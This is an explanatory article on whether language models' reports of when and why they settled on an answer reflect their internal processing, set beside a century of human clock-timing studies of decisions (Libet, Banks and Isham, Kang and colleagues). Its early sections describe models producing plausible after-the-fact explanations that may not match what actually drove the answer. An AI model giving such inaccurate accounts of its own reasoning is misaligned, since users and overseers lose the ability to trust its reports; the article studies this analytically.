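# Testing what language models say about when and why they reached an answer

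## What a report about one's own decision claims

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text one small piece at a time. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. A user can then ask when the model settled on its answer and why it chose that one. The model will nearly always reply, but it takes experiments to find out whether the reply describes anything that happened inside the model.

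In an invented example, a model receives a multiple-choice question about a sick patient, writes forty sentences of reasoning and answers C, malaria. The user asks how it reached that answer. The model replies that it settled on C near the end of its reasoning, because the patient had recently come back from Ghana.

That reply contains two claims. "Near the end" is a timing report, a statement about when the model reached its decision. "Because of the trip" is a basis report, a statement about what made it decide as it did. The timing report is true if the answer was still open for the first thirty sentences or so and fixed after that. The basis report is true if the trip caused the model to give its answer, which roughly means that the same model would have answered differently for a patient who had never left Ohio. This is only roughly right because the fever alone might have been enough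 to produce C as a backup, in which case deleting the trip would not change the answer even though the trip helped cause it.

Neither claim follows from the other. The trip might have settled the answer before the model wrote any reasoning, which would make the basis report right and the timing report wrong. Or the model might have been undecided until sentence 35 and then chosen C because the user had hinted at it earlier, in which case only the timing report is right. The basis report's plausibility is only weak evidence that it is true. A trip to Ghana is a good reason to suspect malaria, so a model that has to justify C will probably mention the trip whether or not it affected the answer.

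### How a model produces an answer and then an explanation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. These models work from left to right, so what a model computes at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

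At each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which adds something to the list. Lecture slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2025) depict the activations as a stream running upwards at every token. Inside a layer, an operation called attention moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one, and a second operation then works on the current token alone. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token based on those scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next one.

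This one loop produces the forty sentences (the reasoning trace, or chain of thought), the letter C and the later explanation. The standard design keeps no log of decisions for the model to look up. When the user asks how it got to C, the model generates an explanation through further computation, after the answer already exists. That computation may draw on what happened earlier, but the model has also learned from a huge amount of writing in which people explain their choices, and that alone would be enough to produce a fluent explanation.

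### What the later reply can draw on

If the trace is still in the model's context (the text it receives as input), the explanation has two sources. One is the visible text, where sentence 36 might read "so malaria fits best". The other is a set of numbers that the model computed from its activations at every earlier token and layer and stored so that attention can reuse them. Through these numbers, the explanation could reflect something about the model's state at sentence 12 that sentence 12 does not express.

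The route exists in real models. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the activations at one of ten token positions without changing the text, then asked the model which position they had altered. They traced its answers to one or two attention heads at the last token of the prompt. When they made those heads attend to a different position, the model most often named that position instead.

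The store is incomplete, though. Attention at a given layer can use only the states that earlier tokens had when they entered that layer. The model uses its final output scores to pick the next token, then discards them. If the model would have given answer B a 60% chance at sentence 20, that figure is not stored, although it might be possible to estimate it from what the lower layers hold.

In an ordinary run, the contents of this store follow entirely from the text, so it is not a private memory. The same model given the same tokens will compute the same activations again, apart from rounding differences. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) points out that any model could receive another model's conversation and continue it as if it had been the one talking, and that one could even think of a new instance starting at every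 turn. A second copy of the model that reads the forty sentences therefore has the same material to work from as the copy that wrote them. This is a large part of why experimenters alter activations directly, so that the model's internal state no longer follows from the text alone.

Often, however, the model no longer has its reasoning trace when it is asked about its decision. OpenAI describes each text request to its models as independent and stateless, so the request must include anything the model needs to know about the conversation. In an example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the period of GPT-5.5, the questions and answers carry over from one step to the next but the reasoning does not. Some models now accept a setting that restores earlier reasoning. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the trace from an earlier turn is left out of the next turn's context unless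 the model called an outside tool during the earlier turn. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, usable reasoning stays in context for the company's recent models if the developer's code sends it back. If it drops out, Claude "answers without that reasoning".

One of these settings, described in Anthropic's *Context editing*, clears old reasoning to save space. If a developer turns it on without choosing how much to keep, each new user message clears the reasoning from every earlier turn. In the malaria case, the question "when did you decide?" is such a message, so asking it removes the trace. Clearing also invalidates the stored activations from that point on, so the model has to process its own "C" again in a context without the forty sentences. Nothing about sentence 35 remains except what the visible answer happens to repeat. The model can still reply "near the end", and that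 reply will look the same as one given with the reasoning still in context.

### Why "the moment of decision" needs a measure

"Near the end" places the decision in token time, at a position in the text. Work on activations adds a second ordering, by depth within a single pass through the layers. Zou and colleagues found that middle-layer activations at the last token of their prompts already differed between runs in which the model would report a change and runs in which it would not. Which position the researchers had altered became readable only in a later layer, layer 24 in the smallest of their three models. Both signals appear before the model outputs its first token. "The model decides early" can therefore mean before the first sentence of the trace or in an early layer at the last token, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

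Even in token time, it isn't obvious which event "decided" refers to. Suppose someone stops the malaria trace after every sentence and makes the model answer at once, a method called forced answering. The model gives B at first, switches to C at sentence 10, returns to B at 15, and gives C from sentence 22 onwards. The trace doesn't state outright that the answer is C until sentence 36. Yet a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the model's activations, predicts C better than chance before the trace begins. The decision could reasonably be placed before the trace or at sentence 10, 22 or 36, and "near the end" describes only the last of these well.

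The commitment point is the earliest place in a trace after which the model's answer, by a stated measure, no longer changes. Measured by forced answering, it is sentence 22 in this example. Models pick tokens partly at random, so at sentence 20 the model might answer C in seven tries out of ten, and researchers have to decide whether that counts as settled.

The choice of measure and task matters in published work too. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forces the model to answer after each reasoning step. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a probe, which can sometimes read a model's decision to call a tool before the model has written any reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) also uses probes, on a model that reasons about whether to intervene in a conversation, but the decision becomes clearly readable only at the end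 of the trace. These results can all be correct, so a study that scores a timing report against the moment of decision must say how it identified that moment.

### What would make such a report introspective

With a measure, one can check whether a report is true, but most researchers require more than accuracy before they call a report introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, sets out four conditions, the first of which is accuracy. The second is grounding, which means that the description must depend causally on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey's example of an ungrounded report is a model calling itself a transformer-based language model. The description is true, but the model may produce the phrase because training taught it to, without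 inspecting anything.

The malaria reply could fail in the same way. People often describe themselves as weighing the evidence and making up their minds towards the end. Suppose the model has learned to give that description every time. If forced answers for this question happened to settle at sentence 35, the timing report would be accurate. But if the model also replied "near the end" for twenty other questions on which its answer settled by sentence 3, the first report would be accurate without being grounded. A single reply can't show this, so a test has to move the commitment point and check whether the report moves with it.

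A report can also be wrong but grounded. If a model always places its decision ten sentences too late, every report is wrong, but each is still grounded because the reported point moves with the actual one. Such reports are arguably more useful than ones that are right but ungrounded, since anyone who knows about the lag can subtract it.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, draw the same distinction by asking whether a model's true claims about itself arise because they are true. Their experiments concern lasting preferences that training put into the model's weights, so they can ask about a preference in a fresh context where the model cannot see its earlier choices. This doesn't work for a decision made within a single trace, because the decision exists only in that trace, and a model that still has the trace can simply read it.

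Lindsey's third condition, internality, requires the causal route from state to description to run inside the model, not through text it has already produced. A model that reports "around sentence 36" because it read "so malaria fits best" there does not meet this condition. The fourth condition is that the model must represent the fact about its own state, rather than the state directly causing the words. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about" in response to the question, then says "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is accurate and the stimulation caused it internally, but the model did not register what it was thinking about before it said the last word. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for this condition, from experiments that inject concepts into activations.

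Comșa and Shanahan set a considerably weaker standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. In the first of their two cases, both involving Google's Gemini models, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which included having "read the poem aloud several times". Gemini had no way to read aloud, and they attribute the whole account to imitation of human writers.

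The second case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into picking each token. Gemini mostly denied having a temperature when asked directly, but did better when asked to write a sentence about elephants first and judge from that. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. When the setting was high, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the judgement through the sentence. They present it as an illustration and make no claim about how often it works.

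Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a report can be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes without being introspection. In their example, someone takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the reading. The person correctly says they have a fever, but hardly anyone would call this introspection. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. This is a version of privileged access, an advantage in reporting on oneself over an observer who has the same text.

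They also reran the temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models from 2024 and 2025. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and neither group beat chance. This weakens the main example used to support the lightweight definition. Temperature acts after the last layer and affects later activations only through the words it helps to pick, so the models had no internal route to the setting, and the result is weaker evidence about their access to their own activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Binder and colleagues did find an advantage on a different task, where a model they had trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records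 of that behaviour.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, don't think privileged access is enough either. They describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some internal state passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable, and its causal route is direct and internal, but nothing in it monitors the state as a state. They want evidence of a second-order process that represents the model's first-order processing. Zou and colleagues require less, and accept the detection of an internal change as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. The dispute may not matter much to someone who only wants to know when an answer settled, because a crude mechanism that reliably identified the commitment point would be enough.

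Internality matters more in practice, but it is hard to apply to reasoning traces because some of the deciding may happen in the text. If the model is working through a calculation and the result appears in sentence 35, it can date the decision correctly by rereading that sentence. A developer who has the trace learns nothing new from such a report, but a user might, since some companies withhold the raw text. OpenAI, for example, shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning. If the answer was fixed before the first sentence and the model wrote the trace around it, rereading gives a date that is too late, however carefully the model rereads.

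## The rotating clock and the errors in reading it

People who are asked when they made a decision have no reasoning trace to reread. Psychologists have still collected these timing reports for well over a century, usually with a clock, and much of that work is about errors in the reports.

### Turning a dial position into a time

A person watches a pointer, or a spot of light, sweep quickly round a dial while an event occurs, such as a beep, the person's own keypress or an urge to press the key. The person remembers where the pointer was when the event occurred and reports the position afterwards. Because the pointer moves at a constant, known speed, experimenters can convert the position into a time.

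In the best-known version, which the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet used, the dial has 60 divisions like a watch, but the spot goes round in 2,560 milliseconds (ms) instead of a minute, so each division lasts about 42.7 ms. Suppose someone presses a key when the spot is at 30 and reports 40. The signed error is the reported time minus the actual time, which is +10 divisions, or about +427 ms. A positive error means that the report is too late. In principle, the person could instead have been 50 divisions too early. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) point out in *Decoding time from space* that experimenters assume nobody is wrong by more than half a turn.

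The calculation requires the actual time of the event. A computer can log a keypress, but nothing logs an urge, so experimenters subtract the time of the movement instead. In one of Libet's sessions, a student's reported urges came 2.1 divisions before the movement on average, which is −90 ms. This is the interval between the report and the movement, not the error in the report, because nobody knows when the urges occurred.

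### From star transits to intentions

The method comes from astronomy. Eighteenth-century observers timed a star's passage by "eye and ear", listening to a clock while they watched the star cross a line in the telescope. David Kinnebrook, assistant to the Astronomer Royal Nevil Maskelyne at Greenwich, lost his job in 1796 because his times disagreed with Maskelyne's. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel later showed that even well-trained observers differ from one another by a constant amount, which he called the personal equation.

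Wilhelm Wundt brought the task into the psychology laboratory in the nineteenth century. His "complication clock" took its name from the idea that the mind fuses sensory input with the observer's state of attention, so he did not expect observers to report the pointer's position accurately. In experiments that Moritz Geiger published in 1903, observers reported positions that were too early when the pointer moved slowly and too late when it moved fast. Long practice made the late errors larger.

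For decades, researchers mostly used the clock to study how people perceive outside events. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, applied it to intentions. They asked students to flex the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, and to let the urge appear without planning it. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, which served as time zero. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that builds up before voluntary movements. The signal from a single movement was too noisy to use, so each measurement was an average over 40 movements. After each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Researchers call this reported time W.

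The main data came from five students, who made 37 series of movements. W averaged 204 ms before the muscle became active. In 20 series in which the students described every movement as spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 535 ms before the muscle became active. The readiness potential therefore came before the reported intention, by about 350 ms. This gap was about 800 ms in series where students remembered planning some of the movements. It was only 87 ms in five series in which the main voltage shift came unusually late, although a second way of measuring the onset of the readiness potential gave a gap above 300 ms there too.

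The result became famous because of what it seemed to imply about free will. The reasoning, as Haggard and Libet set it out in a later exchange, is that the conscious intention could set off the brain's preparation for the movement if it comes before the readiness potential, but must be a consequence of that preparation if it comes afterwards.

The argument depends on both times being right, and the brain signal is in dispute. Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013), in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, note that similar potentials occur when people merely expect a stimulus, and even when they decide not to move. The slope may also be partly a product of averaging. If movements start whenever randomly fluctuating activity crosses a threshold, then lining up the recordings at the crossing and averaging backwards shows a gradual build-up even though no event started it. Libet and colleagues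 considered a version of this idea and replied that something would still have to start the drift towards the threshold, but in the newer models noise is enough to do so. In an earlier experiment with seven people, Guggisberg and colleagues used a signal more specific to the motor cortex. It began to distinguish left from right movements 194 ms before the movement, while the people reported that their intention arose 255 ms before it, so there was no sign that the intention came after the signal.

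### Calibrating with a pulse to the skin

Libet and colleagues knew that people might misread the clock, so they also had the students time an event whose onset was known, a faint pulse delivered to the back of the hand at irregular moments. The students reported where the spot had been when they felt the pulse. On average, their answers put the pulse 47 ms before it was delivered. Nobody can feel a pulse before it arrives, so the 47 ms must be a reading error. Subtracting this error from W moves the average reported time of the intention from about −200 to about −150 ms, which slightly lengthens the gap between the brain signal and the intention.

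Some individuals made large errors that the average doesn't show. One student's mean error reached −217 ms in one session, and another's reached +135 ms. For the second student, subtracting the error in that session shrank the gap between brain signal and intention from 175 ms to 40 ms. With the alternative measure of onset, the order of the signal and the intention reversed.

The students also timed their own movements, and put them 86 ms before the muscle became active. After the correction based on skin pulses, their reports were still about 40 ms early. Libet and colleagues suggested that people become aware of the brain's outgoing command rather than the movement itself. That may be right, but an error in reading the clock that affects actions and not skin pulses would produce the same gap.

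### Why people misread the clock

Han and colleagues write a reported time as a sum:

t′ = t + ε₁ + ε₂

Here t is when the event happened, ε₁ is the delay before the person becomes aware of it, and ε₂ is the net effect of everything else that shifts the reading. The delay is always positive, but ε₂ can be negative, and if it is larger in size than the delay, the reported time is earlier than the event. Experimenters often compare reports of one event under two conditions and hope that both terms cancel. They cancel only if the conditions don't differ in, for example, where people look or what they attend to.

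Pointer speed affected the times people reported in some studies but not all. Pockett and Miller found no effect of speed on when people said they had moved. The most direct evidence on reported intentions comes from *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* (Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues, 2022), in which 25 people pressed a key at will while the researchers varied one feature of the clock at a time. People reported intentions closer to the keypress when the pointer took 1,280 ms per turn than when it took 2,560 or 5,120 ms. Their reported times were also earlier when the dial had marks every 30 divisions than when it had marks every five or none. (Han and colleagues' summary reverses this result.) Pointer length and dial size made no significant difference.

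Ivanof and colleagues planned to test 40 people, but the pandemic stopped them from reaching that number. They also did not record brain activity. People's reports on the fastest clock correlated poorly with their reports on the other clocks, so part of the speed effect may arise because the fastest pointer moves too quickly to read. Still, the time of a real intention can't depend on the markings on the dial.

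People also tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, which makes the times they report from a clock too late. Psychologists call this representational momentum. Geiger's subjects reported times that were too late for sounds that came while the pointer was descending on the right of the dial, and too early for sounds that came while it was climbing on the left, roughly as if gravity were pulling the remembered position down.

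Attention can make the reported time earlier or later. Wundt argued that people place an event earlier if they are attending to it, an effect called prior entry. Much more recently, Cao found that how people spread their visual attention around the dial predicts where they report seeing the pointer, and shifting attention in a follow-up experiment also shifted the reports. Attending to an intention may also alter the brain activity that researchers want to compare with the report. In *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions*, Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2006) recall their earlier finding that activity in the presupplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, increased when people had to time their intentions.

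Some of the trouble is that the events being timed aren't instantaneous. A keypress usually lasts more than 200 ms, and Pockett and Miller's participants gave earlier times when asked to report its beginning than when asked to report its end. Most studies don't specify which one participants should report. The beginning and end of an urge are even less clear, so the instructions matter more. Guggisberg and Mottaz argue that people asked when they "felt the urge to move" probably report when the decision became final. People asked when they began considering the movement might give a much earlier time. The order of tasks may also matter. In Libet's data, W was about 50 ms earlier in sessions where the students had already completed a series of trials timing their movements, though the statistical evidence was borderline.

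Together these errors are large compared with the intervals being measured. Han and colleagues cite a study by Miller and colleagues in which people's average errors in timing a sound ranged from −40 to +33 ms, and one person's reports typically varied across trials with a standard deviation of about 111 ms. Across studies, group average errors for sounds range from −166 to +95 ms. When Miller and colleagues asked for decision times, people placed the decision after the keypress in 10–15% of reports.

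### Moving the report after the action

Events after an action cannot change when the person decided to act. If they change the time the person reports, they must be affecting only the report.

Temporal binding is the most widely studied shift of this kind. People report when a keypress or a tone occurred on its own, and then again when the keypress causes the tone about 250 ms later. In the second case they report the keypress later and the tone earlier, so the reported times are closer together. Many researchers have treated the size of this shift as an indirect measure of how much control people feel they have over the tone, but attention may explain part of it. Haggard and Cole found that the two reported times almost merged when people learned which event to report only after they had pressed the key. The clock's moving pointer does not fully explain binding, because Muth and colleagues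 still found it in most cases when people judged time from a spoken sequence of letters.

Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, applied the same idea to decisions. They played a beep 5 to 60 ms after people acted, so that the action seemed to have happened later than it did. The later the beep, the later people reported deciding. At every delay except 5 ms, they reported deciding after their muscles had started the movement. In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on video, and delaying the picture by 120 ms made them report deciding 44 ms later.

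Banks and Isham conclude that people largely infer their decision time from when they seem to have acted, and that any earlier brain event has at most a small influence. The beep result supports an inference of some kind. The video result is harder to interpret, because reports copied entirely from the picture would have moved by 120 ms, and the actual reports moved by little more than a third of that. The smaller shift might reflect a real memory of deciding, or an inference that combined the delayed picture with the feeling of the hand moving, which was not delayed.

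In *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, Lau and colleagues (2007) applied a magnetic pulse over the presupplementary motor area, either immediately after a spontaneous action or 200 ms later. People then reported the intention as earlier and the action as later, by a similar amount at both delays. Control experiments indicated that the effect depended on the site of the pulse and did not last indefinitely. They conclude that the experienced onset of an intention depends at least in part on brain activity after the action. They propose that the brain estimates the time by combining several noisy cues, and that the pulse changes how it combines them. A rule that subtracts a fixed interval from the time of the action can't explain the result, because the reported times of the intention and the action moved in opposite directions.

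A shifted timing report can affect other judgements. Isham (2020), in *Temporal experience modifies future thoughts*, had people listen to statements such as "I like red more than blue" and press a key to agree or disagree. In half of the trials, a tone sounded 40 ms after the keypress. People who reported their decision time placed it 371 ms before the keypress with the tone and 411 ms before it without. They also rated the decisions as slightly harder with the tone (2.21 against 2.08 on a five-point scale). A second group heard the same tones but did not report decision times, and the tone had no detectable effect on their ratings.

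Isham then tested the reverse by telling people that a set of statements was easy or difficult. This changed their ratings but did not significantly change their reported decision times. Isham concludes that reported times influence judgements of difficulty and not the other way round. The evidence that judgements of difficulty don't influence reported times is fairly weak, because each experiment had 24 people in the relevant group, too few to rule out an effect. In the first experiment, people who had to report a decision time also answered faster, about 1.2 seconds after the statement ended compared with about 2 seconds for the others, so asking for a timing report may have changed how people decided.

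### Asking before the action

Matsuhashi and Hallett (2008) estimated when intentions begin without using a clock. They played tones at random moments while people made movements at their own pace. People who already intended to move when a tone sounded had to cancel the movement, and the others could ignore the tone. If a movement followed a tone, the person therefore did not yet intend it when the tone sounded. Matsuhashi and Hallett based their estimate on how close to a movement such tones still occurred. According to Guggisberg and Mottaz, the estimate was 1.4 seconds before the movement on average, about seven times as early as Libet's figure.

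Later studies also found that probing gives earlier times. In *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (2016), the same 12 people did both tasks, and the probes put the intention about 2 seconds earlier than the clock did. In *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026), probes interrupted people between words as they typed. From about a second before they would have started the next word, people were more likely than not to report an intention.

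Guggisberg and Mottaz take the early times as evidence that the clock misses part of the experience. In their account, an intention builds up gradually in consciousness, and the clock measures only when the person later notices it. But a probe might also create the awareness it measures. Someone who hears the tone has to check whether they are about to move, and may find a half-formed readiness they would not otherwise have noticed.

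*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) found some support for this second reading. Participants had to stop whenever they heard a tone and then say whether they had been preparing to move. In some trials the tone came too late to stop them from pressing the key. Without those trials, the readiness potential before the tone was no larger when people said "yes" than when they said "no". Adding those trials back to the "yes" trials restored the familiar slope, which may explain why earlier probe studies had found it. The paper's computer models suggest that people can consult this fluctuating activity when a task demands it, and that the early build-up does not mark the start of a conscious intention.

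### Whether calibration carries over to intentions

Researchers can measure the clock's errors only on events with known times, such as tones, pulses and keypresses, but since Libet they have mainly wanted to use it for events whose times they don't know. Libet and colleagues conceded that the onset of an urge cannot be "directly or objectively validated" as the onset of a skin pulse can.

They instead had the students report the time in two ways. In some sessions the students named a position on the dial, and in others they said only whether the urge had come before or after a position where the spot later stopped. The two methods gave similar times. The students also placed wanting to move more than 100 ms before moving, so they were not just reporting the movement twice. These reports were consistent, but both methods rely on the same moving spot and the same memory of it, so they would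 share most errors. Students who believed that wanting comes before moving could also have reported that order by inferring it.

The skin correction removes the error from W only if people become aware of an urge with the same delay as a pulse to the hand, and misplace the spot by the same amount in both cases. Danquah and colleagues found that people report touches later than sounds or flashes, so a correction based on touch would not be exactly right even for another sense. There is less reason to expect it to be right for an intention, which has no known onset and may build up slowly.

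Ordinary misreadings of the dial, which average some tens of milliseconds in most calibrations, probably would not account for a gap of 350 ms for the average person. The probe studies suggest that a mistake about which event people are reporting could easily account for it. The beep and the magnetic pulse don't show whether reports are grounded in the decision, because a report could depend on the real decision and still pick up an error afterwards. Neither intervention moved the decision itself, which a test of grounding would have to do.

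### Whether there is a single moment to report

Some critics think better calibration would not be enough. A pointer is in one place at a time, so every answer on the dial assigns the event to one instant and puts it before or after every other event. Han and colleagues argue that this favours theories in which intention, planning and movement follow one another in separate steps. If the brain instead prepares several possible actions at once and lets them compete, there may be no separate intention whose start anyone could report. Guggisberg and Mottaz similarly argue that someone whose inclination to move grows over a second has to pick some level at which to call it an intention, and a high level gives a late W. When Fahle and colleagues let people show their inclination continuously with a joystick, awareness of the decision appeared much earlier.

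Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the Observer*, accept that over long intervals one can sort events into those a person has already observed and those they have not. They argue that this is not possible over very short intervals, because the observing is spread across a large part of the brain. A signal can reach one area before another, and there is no single place where its arrival counts as the moment of experience. If they are right, whether the intention came before the brain signal might have no exact answer when the gap is as short as those Libet measured.

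The objection has less force when the question doesn't require precise timing. Park and colleagues used the clock to show that people tend to start voluntary actions while breathing out. A breath takes 4 to 5 seconds, so it hardly matters if the intention was spread over a few hundred milliseconds. Parallel processes don't rule out timing altogether either. Han and colleagues suggest that researchers could still use a clock to find when a competition between actions ends, or to compare the times of separate processes that overlap.

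They would also trust a clock result more if a method with different weaknesses agreed with it. In one case, people reported recognising the object in a picture before they felt pleasure or disgust at it, and experiments in which people judged only which came first gave the same order. In the closest case for decisions, Kang and colleagues had people judge the direction of moving dots, and people reported deciding earlier when the direction was easier to see.

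## Checking a reported decision time against behaviour

Nobody can observe the moment of a decision directly, but some reports of it are clearly wrong. Someone who presses a key in response to a tone must have decided after the tone and before the keypress. In *Subjective reports of stimulus, response, and decision times in speeded tasks* (2010), Miller and colleagues ran four experiments in which people responded to tones and reported when the tone had sounded, when they had decided or when they had pressed the key. The researchers counted the decision reports that were implausibly early or late, and checked whether changes to the task affected reported decision times and response times in the same way. They concluded that the reports are "not very accurate" but may be usable for some purposes.

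This check catches only large errors. If the tone and the keypress are 400 ms apart, any reported time between them will pass. A stricter check requires another measurable quantity that depends on when the person decided. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017) used the person's accuracy in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*.

### Judging dots and setting a clock

Five people watched a display of moving dots and judged whether the dots were drifting left or right overall. In each trial, some of the dots moved together and the rest reappeared in random places. The motion strength, C, is the proportion that moved together, with a positive sign for rightward motion and a negative sign for leftward motion. The proportion ranged from 0, where there was no right answer, to 0.512, where the direction was obvious.

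A small clock hand turned in the middle of the dots once every 2.7 seconds. Most displays lasted 0.8 seconds. After the dots vanished, people waited up to another 0.8 seconds for a beep, moved a cursor left or right to give their answer, and then set the clock hand to where it had been when they decided. The wait matters because people in Banks and Isham's experiments seemed to infer their decision time partly from when they had acted. In this experiment, the experimenters controlled when people could act, so the time of the action gave no information about the time of the decision.

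Each participant first practised timing beeps with the clock until they were within 200 ms in 80% of trials, then completed between 870 and 2,030 trials.

Four of the five participants reported deciding earlier when the motion was stronger. Real decision times would follow this pattern, but so would the reports of someone who set the clock according to how hard each trial felt. To tell these apart, Kang and colleagues needed a theory that predicts exactly how decision times should change with difficulty.

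### How decision time determines accuracy

They used the theory of evidence accumulation to a bound, also known as drift diffusion. A person starts with a running total of zero. Each instant of motion pushes the total up if it looks rightward and down if it looks leftward, with a lot of noise. The person decides "right" when the total reaches an upper bound, +B, or "left" when it reaches a lower bound, −B, and ignores any later motion. A higher B makes decisions slower and more accurate.

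In a short time δt, the total changes by a random amount, which comes from a normal distribution with mean μδt and variance δt. The drift, μ, depends on the dots and on the person:

μ = κ(C − C₀)

The sensitivity, κ, is how much evidence the person gets from a given motion strength, relative to the noise. The bias, C₀, is the motion strength at which the evidence favours neither direction on average. Someone with a C₀ of 0.01 treats 1% rightward motion as directionless, so they lean slightly towards answering "left".

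The probability of answering "right" follows from a symmetry argument. Take any path of the running total that ends at +B and turn it upside down, so that it ends at −B. With this normal distribution, a step of size s is e^(2μs) times as likely as a step of −s. The steps in the original path add up to B, so multiplying their ratios together makes that path e^(2μB) times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair of paths, and therefore for the two answers as a whole. Solving for the probability of "right" gives

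P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2Bκ(C − C₀)))

This is a logistic function of 2Bκ(C − C₀), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the motion goes from strongly leftward to strongly rightward.

The running total drifts by μ per second on average, so its average value at the moment of decision is μ times the mean decision time. The total is always at one of the bounds at that moment, so its average value is also B × (P(right) − P(left)), which equals B × tanh(Bμ), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Setting the two equal gives a mean decision time of (B/μ) × tanh(Bμ). To convert this to the clock report, Kang and colleagues add a constant called the non-decision time. It covers the delay before motion on the screen affects the running total and any constant error in reading or remembering the clock.

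mean reported time = (B / μ) × tanh(Bμ) + non-decision time

B, κ and C₀ appear in both formulas, so someone who estimates them from the reported times can calculate the accuracy. The mean decision time is B² when the motion strength equals C₀ and close to zero when the motion is very strong, so the difference between the slowest and fastest average reports determines B. The rate at which reports get earlier as motion strengthens determines κ, and the motion strength with the slowest reports is C₀.

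### Predicting choices from the clock

For the first person, the fit to the reported times gave B = 0.62, κ = 40.4, C₀ = 0.007 and a non-decision time of 131 ms. With 3.2% rightward motion, 2Bκ(C − C₀) is 2 × 0.62 × 40.4 × 0.025, or about 1.25. The formula then predicts that this person will answer "right" in 78% of trials. With 3.2% leftward motion it predicts the correct answer, "left", in 88%, because of the small bias. The same calculation for other motion strengths gives:

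| Rightward motion | Mean reported time, from the fit | Predicted "right" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 512 ms | 41% |
| 3.2% | 472 ms | 78% |
| 6.4% | 371 ms | 95% |
| 12.8% | 257 ms | 99.8% |
| 51.2% | 161 ms | almost 100% |

Kang and colleagues did this for all five people. They used the choices only to select which trials' times to fit, not to fit the curve that predicts accuracy. The predictions were close to the choices of four people. When the researchers shuffled a person's reported times across motion strengths and repeated the calculation, the predictions were nearly always worse (p-values from 0.002 to 0.045 for the four). The predictions also depended on whose reports were used, since none of 531,441 ways of swapping fitted values among the four people predicted their choices better than their own values did.

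Shuffling is a weak control because it removes any connection between reports and difficulty, which would remain if someone were using the clock to rate difficulty. To test for this, the researchers replaced the reported times with smooth curves that also rose with difficulty, in shapes from a flattened semicircle to a sharp spike, and scaled each curve to match the real reports as closely as possible. One peaked curve captured 88% of the variation in the average reports but predicted choices much less well than the reports did. Only curves almost identical to the real reports predicted choices equally well. Someone rating difficulty would have had to produce, by chance, the particular curve that accumulation requires.

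People might instead have been using the clock to rate their confidence, which depends partly on how long a decision took. In some trials the dots lasted only 0.2 seconds. People were generally less accurate in these trials, so if they were rating their confidence, they should have been less confident and set the clock later. They actually set it between 64 and 401 ms earlier. This counts against the confidence explanation, although people may have taken the early disappearance of the dots as a cue that they must have decided early.

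The fifth person's reports did not predict his choices (p = 0.71), but he does not seem to have decided differently from the others. In a later experiment, the same people answered as soon as they were ready, so the researchers could measure their response times. His choices and response times fitted the accumulation model well, with a sensitivity similar to the one estimated from his earlier choices. He had also passed the training with beeps, so being able to time a sound with the clock was evidently not enough to make his decision reports valid, which illustrates the worry about Libet's skin-pulse correction.

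For the other four people, sensitivity estimated from clock settings in the first experiment correlated at 0.97 with sensitivity estimated from choices and response times in the second. A correlation across four people is weak evidence by itself, but they set the clock before the behaviour it predicted had happened.

### Comparing evidence before and after the decision

If someone has reached a bound and stopped, motion that comes afterwards should not affect their answer. Kang and colleagues tested this using chance fluctuations in the dots. Even with the motion strength at 0%, the dots in a given trial might drift slightly right in the first half and slightly left in the second. They measured the actual net motion in each half of the 0.8-second displays and estimated how strongly each half influenced the answers. For this, they pooled trials at the three weakest motion strengths from the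 four people whose reports had predicted their choices.

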